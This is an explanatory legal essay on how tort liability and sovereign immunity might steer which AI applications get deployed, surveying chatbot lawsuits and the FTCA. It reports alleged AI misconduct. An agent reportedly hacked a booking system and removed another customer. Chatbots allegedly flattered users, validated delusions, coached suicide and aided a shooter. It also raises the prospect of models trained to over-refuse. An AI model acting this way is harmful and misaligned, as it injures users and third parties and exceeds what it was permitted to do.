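# Liability shields, sovereign immunity and which AI applications get deployed

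## What are tort liability and sovereign immunity, and how could they steer AI?

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as injuring someone by driving carelessly. Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) are subject to it like any other business. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that tort law will be the main law governing the most advanced AI systems until legislators impose heavier regulation that applies before release.

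Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent, and governments consent to some claims and refuse others. A person injured by an army's or police force's use of an AI system may therefore have no claim, even though a consumer injured by the same system would have one. If the company that supplied the system shares some of the government's protection, it has a reason to prefer the government as a customer. The steering claim is that weaker liability for state uses (uses by or for a military, police, intelligence or other public body) draws enough AI investment and deployment toward them to matter.

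### Negligence, strict liability and damages

Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have, so a company that tested its product properly owes nothing even if the product hurts somebody. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to Shavell's survey of the economics of liability, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

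Product liability, the branch of tort law that requires makers and sellers to pay for harm from defective products, mixes the two. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how it grew. In the early twentieth century, the arrival of the car led judges to let people sue manufacturers they had not bought from directly. Mass production then led judges to hold manufacturers liable for defective goods even if they had taken all reasonable care. Judges reasoned that manufacturers could best prevent defects and could spread the loss through insurance or higher prices, and that customers could hardly prove what had gone wrong inside a factory.

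Those reasons work well for a manufacturing defect, such as a hairline crack that makes a soda bottle explode. They are weaker when the injured person objects to the design of the whole product line or to a missing warning. Most American courts now decide design cases by weighing the product's risks against its benefits, and warning cases by asking what was reasonable, which brings both close to negligence. An AI model that encourages a user's delusions probably doesn't have a manufacturing defect. Ramakrishnan thinks such a failure would count as a design defect if it counted as a product defect at all.

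Compensatory damages repay the victim's loss. A judge or jury can add punitive damages if it finds the defendant's conduct egregious. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by arguing that it had no way to reduce the danger.

### Why the prospect of paying should make companies careful

Compensation is one purpose of all this and deterrence is the other. Shavell's survey puts the theory of deterrence in a short model. Let x be what a company spends on care each time it carries on some activity, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if an accident happens. The total cost to society is

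x + p(x)h

This sum is smallest at some level of spending, x\*. Under strict liability, the company pays both parts of the sum, so it chooses x\* out of self-interest. Under negligence, if courts demand exactly x\*, the company also chooses x\*, because spending less would expose it to damages and spending more would gain it nothing. In theory, both rules produce the right level of care.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of the activity they produce. Under strict liability, a company expands until one more unit of activity brings a benefit equal to x\* + p(x\*)h. Under negligence, a careful company never pays for accidents, so it expands until that benefit falls to x\*, and other people bear the remaining harm. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, adds that strict liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions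 that courts cannot easily police. A construction firm that must pay for every crane accident may replace an old crane, while a firm under negligence may keep it because it would be hard to prove that a newer one was needed.

The steering claim is about how much of each activity companies take on, so this result counts partly against it. If negligence governs consumer AI and courts apply it without error, a careful company pays no damages on consumer uses, so a shield on state uses would save it very little. Consumer uses would carry higher liability costs than shielded state uses only where liability is strict, where companies fall short of due care, or where careful companies still face legal bills, settlements and mistaken verdicts.

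Legal scholars disagree about whether the decision to release a product can itself be negligent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that courts deciding negligence consider only precautions, so a developer that took every available precaution would escape liability for behaviour nobody could predict. Ramakrishnan disagrees, and some case law supports that view. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of an AI model in the same way. If so, ordinary negligence exposes consumer AI to more liability than the simple model implies.

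Bankruptcy limits deterrence because a company can't lose more than its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage and the other with a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the company stands to lose the same amount either way. For the largest harms, bankruptcy therefore already partly shields consumer products, which narrows the difference between consumer and state uses.

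Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the financial loss does. Plaintiffs who have to prove fault also look for evidence of what a company knew, so a rule that stops a case early spares the defendant that scrutiny as well as the damages.

### Sovereign immunity and its justifications

For most of American history, a person injured by a federal employee's tort could get money from the United States only by persuading Congress to pass a private bill. In 1946, Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), which lets people sue the federal government for some torts, subject to a list of exceptions. The government still faces less liability than a company does. Claimants under the Act cannot hold the United States strictly liable or win punitive damages (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

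The argument for sovereign immunity once rested on the maxim that the government can do no wrong. LSU Law's *Current Status of Federal Sovereign Immunity* gives two modern grounds. The first is to protect public money. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) reports that the United States paid about $525 million in FTCA claims in fiscal year 2022. The second is to protect policy decisions. An official who fears a lawsuit may choose the option that keeps the government out of court over the one that serves the public best, and a jury awarding damages over a policing strategy would in effect be judging the strategy.

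The first ground is weaker than it looks, since immunity leaves the cost of an injury with the injured person instead of spreading it over taxpayers. The second ground is that the same threat of liability that should make companies careful might make officials timid. How strongly officials feel that threat is open to question, because federal law protects them from personal liability for torts committed in the course of their work, and Contino and Kuersten note that successful claimants collect from a standing appropriation, the Judgment Fund.

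### Immunity, defences, caps and indemnities

People often use "immunity" for anything that lets a company avoid paying damages. Used this way, the word covers four arrangements that differ in their effects on victims and companies.

Immunity proper is a right not to face trial, whether or not the defendant broke the law. A defence on the merits is a reason the defendant should not be liable, which the defendant must establish in court. The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in February 2026 in GEO Group v. Menocal. Detainees at an immigration detention centre in Colorado had sued the private company that runs it over compulsory unpaid cleaning and work at a dollar a day, and the company argued that the government's own immunity extended to it. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that sovereign immunity does not pass to contractors and that the company had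 at most a defence. A defence protects a company less because the company still faces "the varied rigors and costs of legal proceedings", in Kagan's words, which Mann quotes in *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*. A supplier to the state therefore needs some protection of its own, such as the government contractor defence of Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). According to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts (2025), that defence covers equipment built to reasonably precise specifications that the government approved.

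A cap on damages lets a victim sue but limits how much they can recover. Many American states have capped damages in tort cases, as the policy analyst Dean Ball notes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay another's liabilities. The victim can still sue the company and collect damages, but the party that made the promise covers the cost. Ball observes that cloud computing companies routinely indemnify their customers for low-risk uses. Indemnity and immunity can have much the same effect on a company's finances, but they are nearly opposite for a victim, because immunity removes the claim and indemnity may add a richer party to pay it.

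### The three links of the steering claim

For the steering claim to hold, three things have to be true, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

For liability to steer AI toward government uses, a company must expect to pay less for a similar amount of harm when its customer is a public body. After Menocal, we can't assume this just because the government itself is immune. Companies that sell to consumers may also be less exposed than they seem. Ball describes a "liability wall" around software, which developers sell as is under contracts that disclaim responsibility. He thinks the wall is cracking and that AI may break it. Legislators could also protect civilian AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding developers from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models if the developers submit to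 certification by private bodies.

Companies also have to notice the difference in liability and price it. *The Pentagon Wants Dual-Use Innovation. Patent Law Might Punish It* (Rowles 2026) recounts a partial precedent. After the Supreme Court held in 1918 that patent owners could sue government contractors, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, warned Congress that contractors were hesitating to build Navy equipment, and Congress shielded them. But the threat was patent suits, not injury claims, and Roosevelt wanted the equipment, so he had a reason to overstate the hesitation. Ball, by contrast, thinks managers tend to put the most extreme risks out of mind instead of spending money to reduce them. If so, companies may never consider the part of the difference that concerns catastrophes.

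Finally, investment has to shift as a result. Ramakrishnan comes closest to claiming that it does. He argues that liability rules can distort companies' choices about which markets to enter, and that consumer chatbots, some of whose users have mental-health problems, plausibly carry far more liability risk than equally profitable services for business customers. He gives no data, and he compares consumer products with business services, not military ones. In the same essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published in February 2025, Ball observes more broadly that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, phone masts and social media all had limited liability. This suggests a link, but he lists only successes, and legislators may have protected some of these technologies because they already valued them. Most of them also serve civilians, so even if protection attracts investment,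 that investment need not go toward the state. Economists who study liability and innovation have tried to measure the effect directly.

"Investment" covers both deployment, which means selling, adapting and supporting a model for a particular use, and capability research, which means making models more capable. A company could assign half its sales staff to defence ministries without changing the next model it trains.

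### An invented example

A simple formula shows when a shield would change a company's choice:

Margin = revenue − cost − (expected harm × share of harm the company pays)

Expected harm is the chance of each accident multiplied by its size, added up over the year. The share is below 100% even without a shield, because some victims never sue, some lose in court, and others settle for less than the harm they suffered. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

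| Use | Revenue | Cost | Expected harm | Share paid | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 20 | 15 | 8 | 50% | 1.0 |
| State, with shield | 16 | 14 | 8 | 5% | 1.6 |
| State, without shield | 16 | 14 | 8 | 50% | −2.0 |
| Consumer, larger market | 40 | 15 | 8 | 50% | 21.0 |

In the first two rows, the state use ranks higher than the consumer use, although it brings in less revenue and causes just as much harm. It ranks higher only because of the shield, without which it would lose $2 million. Once the consumer market is worth $40 million, the ranking is the same with or without the shield.

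The result is fragile even in the first case. The shield is worth $3.6 million to the company (45% of $8 million), so it can change which use is more profitable only if their profits would differ by less than that without it. The consumer use would be more profitable again if its revenue were above $20.6 million, or if the shield left the company paying for more than 12.5% of the harm. With the original figures, both uses make money, so a company with enough engineers and computing power would do both. A shield can therefore steer the company only if the two uses compete for something scarce, or if the state use would lose money without the shield.

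The example also understates the shield's drawbacks by holding harm fixed at $8 million. A shield can make a state use of AI more dangerous even if investment doesn't change, because the company has less reason to pay for precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of harm. If the company pays for 50% of the harm, the precaution saves it $2 million, so the company buys it. If the company pays for only 5%, the precaution saves it $200,000, so the company won't buy it unless the government requires it in the contract.

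### Why the effect on capability research is weaker

Ramakrishnan describes foundation models, the large models behind today's leading AI systems, as among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised, with commercial, social, military and political uses. A company pays to train such a model once, before most of those uses exist. It decides whether to train the model by comparing the cost of training with the margins it expects from all the uses combined.

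Suppose the model in the example also serves other customers who bring in a combined margin of $500 million. Without the shield, the company drops the state use and its total is $501 million. With the shield, the total is $502.6 million, about 0.3% more. The shield therefore determines whether the state use goes ahead but barely changes the incentive to train the model. Some exposure to liability also doesn't depend on who the customer is. If a developer guards a model carelessly and thieves use it to hurt people, having sold the model to an army is no defense against the victims' claims.

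The effect is larger when less of the cost is shared. A narrow system trained only to pick out targets in military imagery has no consumer revenue to support it, so a shield affects the whole decision to build it. The effect also grows as state contracts make up more of a company's income. Adapting a general model to a market is an intermediate case, where liability can change the model's behavior without changing its capabilities. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer decides how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever a user used the answer to self-harm, it might train the model to refuse far more often than is good for its users.

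## What do companies risk in court when consumer AI causes harm?

A company sued over an injury blamed on a chatbot has several chances to end the case before a jury hears it. It can first file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claim would fail in law even if every fact the plaintiff alleges were true. If the judge denies the motion, both sides demand documents and question witnesses. The company can then ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to decide. Trial and appeal come after that.

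In the most important rulings on consumer AI so far, courts have refused to dismiss lawsuits. These rulings let plaintiffs seek evidence through discovery, which gives companies good reason to settle, even though the rulings don't establish that a chatbot hurt anybody.

### The main cases and where they stand

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, and Setzer had allegedly fallen in love with one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued Google. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google engineers developed the app's technology, left to found Character Technologies, and later returned to Google, which licensed the technology and supplied cloud computing.

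In Raine v. OpenAI, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine say ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the suit with eleven others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, filed one of the eleven. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

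The number of suits is growing. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). That month, a man with bipolar disorder alleged in a complaint that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

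Two disputes in Florida involve violence against other people. A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. One victim's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026. On 1 June the state of Florida filed its own 83-page complaint, blaming ChatGPT for mass shootings and suicides and seeking to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) puts the potential penalties in the billions.

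In *Starbuck v. Google*, conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot defamed him by falsely accusing him of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and dropped the case.

| Case | Latest reported step | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Settlement agreed, January 2026 | Ends the dispute without a finding of liability |
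| Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT suits | Judge planning the litigation, July 2026 | Nothing about liability |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | Federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, April 2026 | Only that it may run beside the state case |
| Florida State University suits | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits | Nothing yet |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Filed June 2026 | Nothing yet |
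| Starbuck v. Google | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 | Only that the case may proceed |

The settlement in Garcia also covered Google and the founders, and the defendants settled four other families' cases at the same time, ABC 17 News reported. The Garcia settlement still needed a judge's approval, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed the 2025 order that let the case proceed, and that order does not bind other judges. But it is the most detailed court ruling on a chatbot injury claim, and it contains most of the arguments now before other courts.

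### Did the company owe the victim a duty?

A negligence claim fails if the defendant owed the injured person no duty of care. There is generally no legal duty to stop another person from harming themselves unless one has taken custody of that person, as a psychiatric hospital does. The defendants in Garcia relied on this rule, and the plaintiff conceded that they never had custody of her son. Judge Anne Conway still found that they owed a duty, because Florida requires anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, to take care to reduce it. She held that releasing the app to the public had created such a risk.

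This partly supports Ramakrishnan's view that releasing a product can itself be negligent. Conway traced the duty to the release but did not decide whether a careful company would have added age checks, for example, or kept the app off the market.

The Florida State University suits would extend the duty of care further, because the people shot were not ChatGPT users. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, a victim's widow argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody. The duty the widow proposes would be expensive because OpenAI would have to watch the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and it would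 report many who meant no harm.

A company's argument that it could not have foreseen harm is weaker once a particular person in danger has come forward. In April 2026, a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again to plan threats. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order awarded no damages.

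### Is the output protected speech?

Character Technologies' broadest argument was that the First Amendment bars the whole suit. In its motion, the company argued that media and technology companies cannot be liable in tort for allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). American courts have often accepted this argument for older media, rejecting claims that a video game or a role-playing book drove somebody to violence.

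The company argued mainly that its users had a right to receive the characters' messages, rather than that it was the speaker itself. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She thought the defendants had listed similar media without explaining how a language model's output resembles them. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and she doubted whether the same was true of text that no person had chosen to write.

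Goldman, a law professor, thinks this is plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and the real question is who is speaking. He also sees why the defendants avoided that question. A company that calls the output its own speech has a stronger constitutional claim, but it also has a harder time denying that it is the publisher when someone sues for defamation.

Nobody knows how a higher court would rule. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, points out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE considers Conway's analysis cursory. After *Menocal*, government contractors must usually go through the trial court before they can appeal too, so they have no advantage over consumer companies on this point.

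The speech argument also fits some AI products badly. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Breaking into a computer is hard to describe as expression protected by the First Amendment. As companies sell more agents, they will be less able to rely on this defence.

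### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. A chatbot company can argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request. But the statute counts anyone who helped create or develop the information, even in part, as one of its providers, and a chatbot composes each answer itself.

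Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. In Garcia, however, the parties disputed the First Amendment and product liability, not Section 230. The lawyers who asked to coordinate the ChatGPT suits told the Superior Court of California that there was little appellate authority on chatbot litigation.

Social media cases give a rough idea of how the Section 230 defence is faring. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to their services. Her lawyers had challenged the design of the services rather than the posts she saw, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to third parties' content. OpenAI would find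 that argument harder to make, because nearly everything a user reads on ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's own model.

Even where Section 230 applies, it now saves companies less in legal costs. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and neighbouring states, ruled in a social media case that the section is a defence to liability rather than an immunity from suit. Techdirt's *section 230* criticises the decision, arguing that the statute's main value was ending weak cases early, before legal bills mounted.

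Defamation tests the issue most directly because the words themselves are the injury. In Starbuck, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court acknowledged that the case was legally novel but decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents. Her ruling also shows how little a plaintiff must show at this stage. Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and he relies on chatbot output that said so. Adams would not rule out, before any evidence was submitted, that a chatbot could examine its own programming.

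A Munich court found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two publishers to scams, and it ordered Google to stop. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and Google as directly responsible for them, according to Techdirt's *liability*. The injunction is temporary, and German law has no equivalent of Section 230.

### Is a chatbot a defective product?

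If a court treats a chatbot as a product, an injured person can sue under the product liability rules developed for goods such as cars and soda bottles. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT is a product. Legal tradition partly supports that position. A leading summary of American law defines a product as tangible property, but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products.

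Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about the app's design, but not her complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. Her design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Setzer may have been harmed through conversations, but according to Garcia, those conversations could only happen because of the design.

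Plaintiffs' lawyers in the ChatGPT cases have drafted their claims to fall on the design side of this distinction. They object to the chatbot's humanlike mannerisms, its sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with the user), its memory, which stores intimate details, and features that prolong conversations.

Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical, arguing that nobody can describe what is wrong with the app without describing what it wrote. He adds that design choices are expression, and that a missing age check cannot be a defect because the Constitution forbids the government to require one. The US Supreme Court weakened that last point a month after the order, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. His first point is harder to answer, particularly for sycophancy, which is a pattern in the words themselves.

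The legal label may matter less to the company being sued than the dispute over it suggests, since most design and warning claims are close to negligence claims anyway. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what counts as careful. The lack of an accepted standard could help either side, because a company can't show that it met one and a plaintiff can't show that the company broke one.

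The label matters more for suppliers. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer, based on the allegation that Google contributed technology and computing power to the app. Goldman worries that anyone who supplies a model for another company's product could then be strictly liable for what that product does. Developers might respond by refusing to let other companies build on their models. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong, partly because Google's own employees had warned of the dangers. Safety researchers' memos may therefore become the plaintiff's best evidence.

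### What caused the harm?

In its answer in Raine, OpenAI mainly argues that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to the company, ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

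The figure of 100 supports OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked as designed, but it also suggests that the system detected the danger about a hundred times and continued the conversation each time. A jury could treat that as proof that the company could have stepped in. Prior illness is not a complete defence either, because a defendant who makes an existing condition worse can be liable for the worsening. A company that knows vulnerable people use its product will also struggle to argue that their vulnerability was unforeseeable.

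When another person commits a crime, the company can argue that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation. According to the complaint over the Florida State shooting, Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal a murderous purpose. If so, a court might see little difference between ChatGPT and a search engine or a campus map. The complaint is stronger if ChatGPT had access to the questions together. An NBC editor quoted in the same article wrote that ChatGPT had told Ikner a mass shooting would attract more media attention if it involved several children, and the question about the student union looks more suspicious alongside that exchange. A judge or jury would still have to decide from the full transcript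 whether any safeguard would have prevented the attack.

Plaintiffs have a shorter chain of causation to prove when the harm comes from medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lung. Neither case involves a criminal who acted between the advice and the harm. OpenAI can still argue that the user chose to follow a chatbot instead of a doctor, but people use the product because they expect its answers to be useful.

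### Contracts, damages and the size of the bill

Software companies also rely on their terms of service. In Raine, OpenAI argued that the teenager had broken its terms, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. Such terms can help to show misuse, but they offer little protection against the most serious claims. Suzanne Adams's estate and the families in Florida are suing over harm to people who may never have agreed to any terms. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and American courts are reluctant to let a seller of consumer goods disclaim liability for bodily injury. The "as is" contracts that Ball describes protect a company much better when a business customer sues over data the software lost.

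The possible awards are hard to estimate because the parties in Garcia did not disclose their settlement terms and none of the ChatGPT injury suits has produced a reported verdict. Stan puts recent social media verdicts at $375 million.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI faces 50 injury suits and pays $20 million in each, for a total of $1 billion. The lawyers who petitioned for coordination put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025, so that total would be about $1.43 per weekly user. A company could absorb that in its subscription price. The expense would not by itself make consumer chatbots a bad business, so it would not push a company toward government work. That would change if the suits multiplied into the thousands, as they have against social media companies, or if Florida won billions in penalties and other states copied it. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate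 Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use Florida's complaint as a model whether or not it succeeds.

Executives may care more about being sued themselves. In the Garcia order, Conway refused to release the two founders from the case at that stage and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had power over them. After that, the founders could ask again to be released. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* overstates the order by crediting it with piercing the corporate veil, which means making the people behind a company answer for its debts.

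### Insurers' exclusions

Companies can normally insure against an uncertain legal risk by paying a yearly premium, but insurers have begun to limit cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported growing interest in such exclusions.

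Insurers can choose whether to adopt an optional exclusion, so its existence doesn't show that most policies now contain it. Where insurers do adopt one, it affects ordinary businesses that deploy chatbots more than the largest developers, who can pay many claims themselves. These exclusions offer little support for the claim that liability steers which AI applications get deployed, because they depend on whether AI was involved, and a company that sells AI to a police force may find the same wording in its policy.

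### What companies changed after they were sued

Character.AI changed its product the most. Within months of Garcia's October 2024 suit, it built a separate model for users under 18, with stricter content limits, and added parental controls. It later banned minors from open-ended chats, according to The Verge Today's *Characterai google teen suicide settlement* (2026). The ban took effect in November 2025.

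The timing makes the suit a likely cause of the first changes. Its role in the ban is less clear. By then the company had lost its motion to dismiss and faced suits from more families, but the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. These pressures were not independent of the litigation, however. The Center for Humane Technology counts seven states that introduced chatbot bills in 2025 and partly credits cases like Garcia's. The Center is an advocacy group that wants litigation to work, but its account is plausible because lawsuits attract news coverage, which can prompt legislation.

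OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. The timing suggests that the suit at least sped up the release. Other changes are harder to attribute to litigation. In April 2025, four months before the Raine suit, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model conspicuously sycophantic, after users complained and mocked it publicly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when plaintiffs in several suits were blaming that model, but it gave low use as the reason.

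Lawsuits have probably changed consumer products, though nobody can say how much the products would have changed anyway. The ban on minors is the most informative case for the steering claim, because the company cut back the activity itself, as in Shavell's model, and gave up part of its consumer market. It kept selling a restricted product to adults and did not move into military or police work as a result.

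### The European Union's new rules

Companies' liability to consumers is about to become stricter in Europe. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It settles several of the arguments above in the victim's favour.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It exempts only free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, and a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Compensable harm includes medically recognised damage to mental health, which matters for the delusion cases.

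Claims also become easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. It cannot exclude its liability by contract or reduce what it owes the victim because a third party contributed to the harm, though the victim's own fault can reduce that amount.

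Companies keep some defences. In most countries they can argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although they remain responsible for later software updates under their control. The directive's recitals also state that information, such as the contents of e-books and media files, is not a product. European courts will therefore face a version of Conway's problem, which is whether a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is defective software or software that works normally and produces harmful information. The directive does not resolve this question, and it does not cover defamation like Starbuck's or purely financial losses.

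In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans who suffer discrimination or financial loss through careless use of AI must therefore still rely mostly on national law, which varies by member state.

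## When can a government be sued for harm done by its AI?

In the chatbot suits, the parties argue about duty, defects and causation. A person who sues the federal government over an AI system must first show that Congress has agreed to the suit. Congress has agreed to claims over a careless diagnosis in a veterans' hospital, but not to claims over a missile strike abroad.

### What the Federal Tort Claims Act allows

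Under the FTCA, the United States is liable for its employees' torts "to the same extent as a private individual under like circumstances". The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* describes this as the clear consent that the Supreme Court requires before anyone can sue the government. State law determines what counts as a tort. The injured person must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and can sue if the agency denies it or doesn't decide within six months. A judge decides the case without a jury, so the government's lawyers, unlike OpenAI's, don't have to worry about jurors' sympathy for a grieving parent.

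The Act is hard to apply to software errors because it covers only the wrongful acts of government employees, and its definition of an employee leaves out contractors. Suppose the Postal Service tests a self-driving van and the van hits a cyclist. The cyclist has an ordinary negligence claim if the safety driver was asleep. But if the driver did everything right and the software misread a shadow, proving that the van was defective isn't enough, because the Act does not allow strict liability. The cyclist would have to show that an official was careless in choosing the van, setting it up or ignoring earlier faults, and the Act's widest exception protects many choices of that kind.

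### The discretionary function exception

This exception bars claims based on an official's use of discretion, even if the official abused it. The Supreme Court set out the test in two cases.

Berkovitz v. United States (1988) concerned a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that federal regulators had licensed the vaccine without first getting the safety data that their own rules required. The Court first asked whether the officials had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribes exactly what an employee must do and the employee doesn't do it, the discretionary function exception doesn't protect the government. If the employee did have a choice, a court then asks whether it was the kind that involves weighing public policy, such as safety against cost. The Court let the family's case proceed because the alleged rule gave the regulators no choice.

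United States v. Gaubert (1991) made the second step easier for the government. A shareholder had sued over federal regulators' supervision of a failing Texas savings bank. The Court held that the exception can protect day-to-day decisions as well as high-level plans, and that when the rules allow an official to choose, judges should presume the choice was based on policy. It doesn't matter what the official was thinking, as long as the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis". The Court's example of an unprotected act was careless driving on a work errand.

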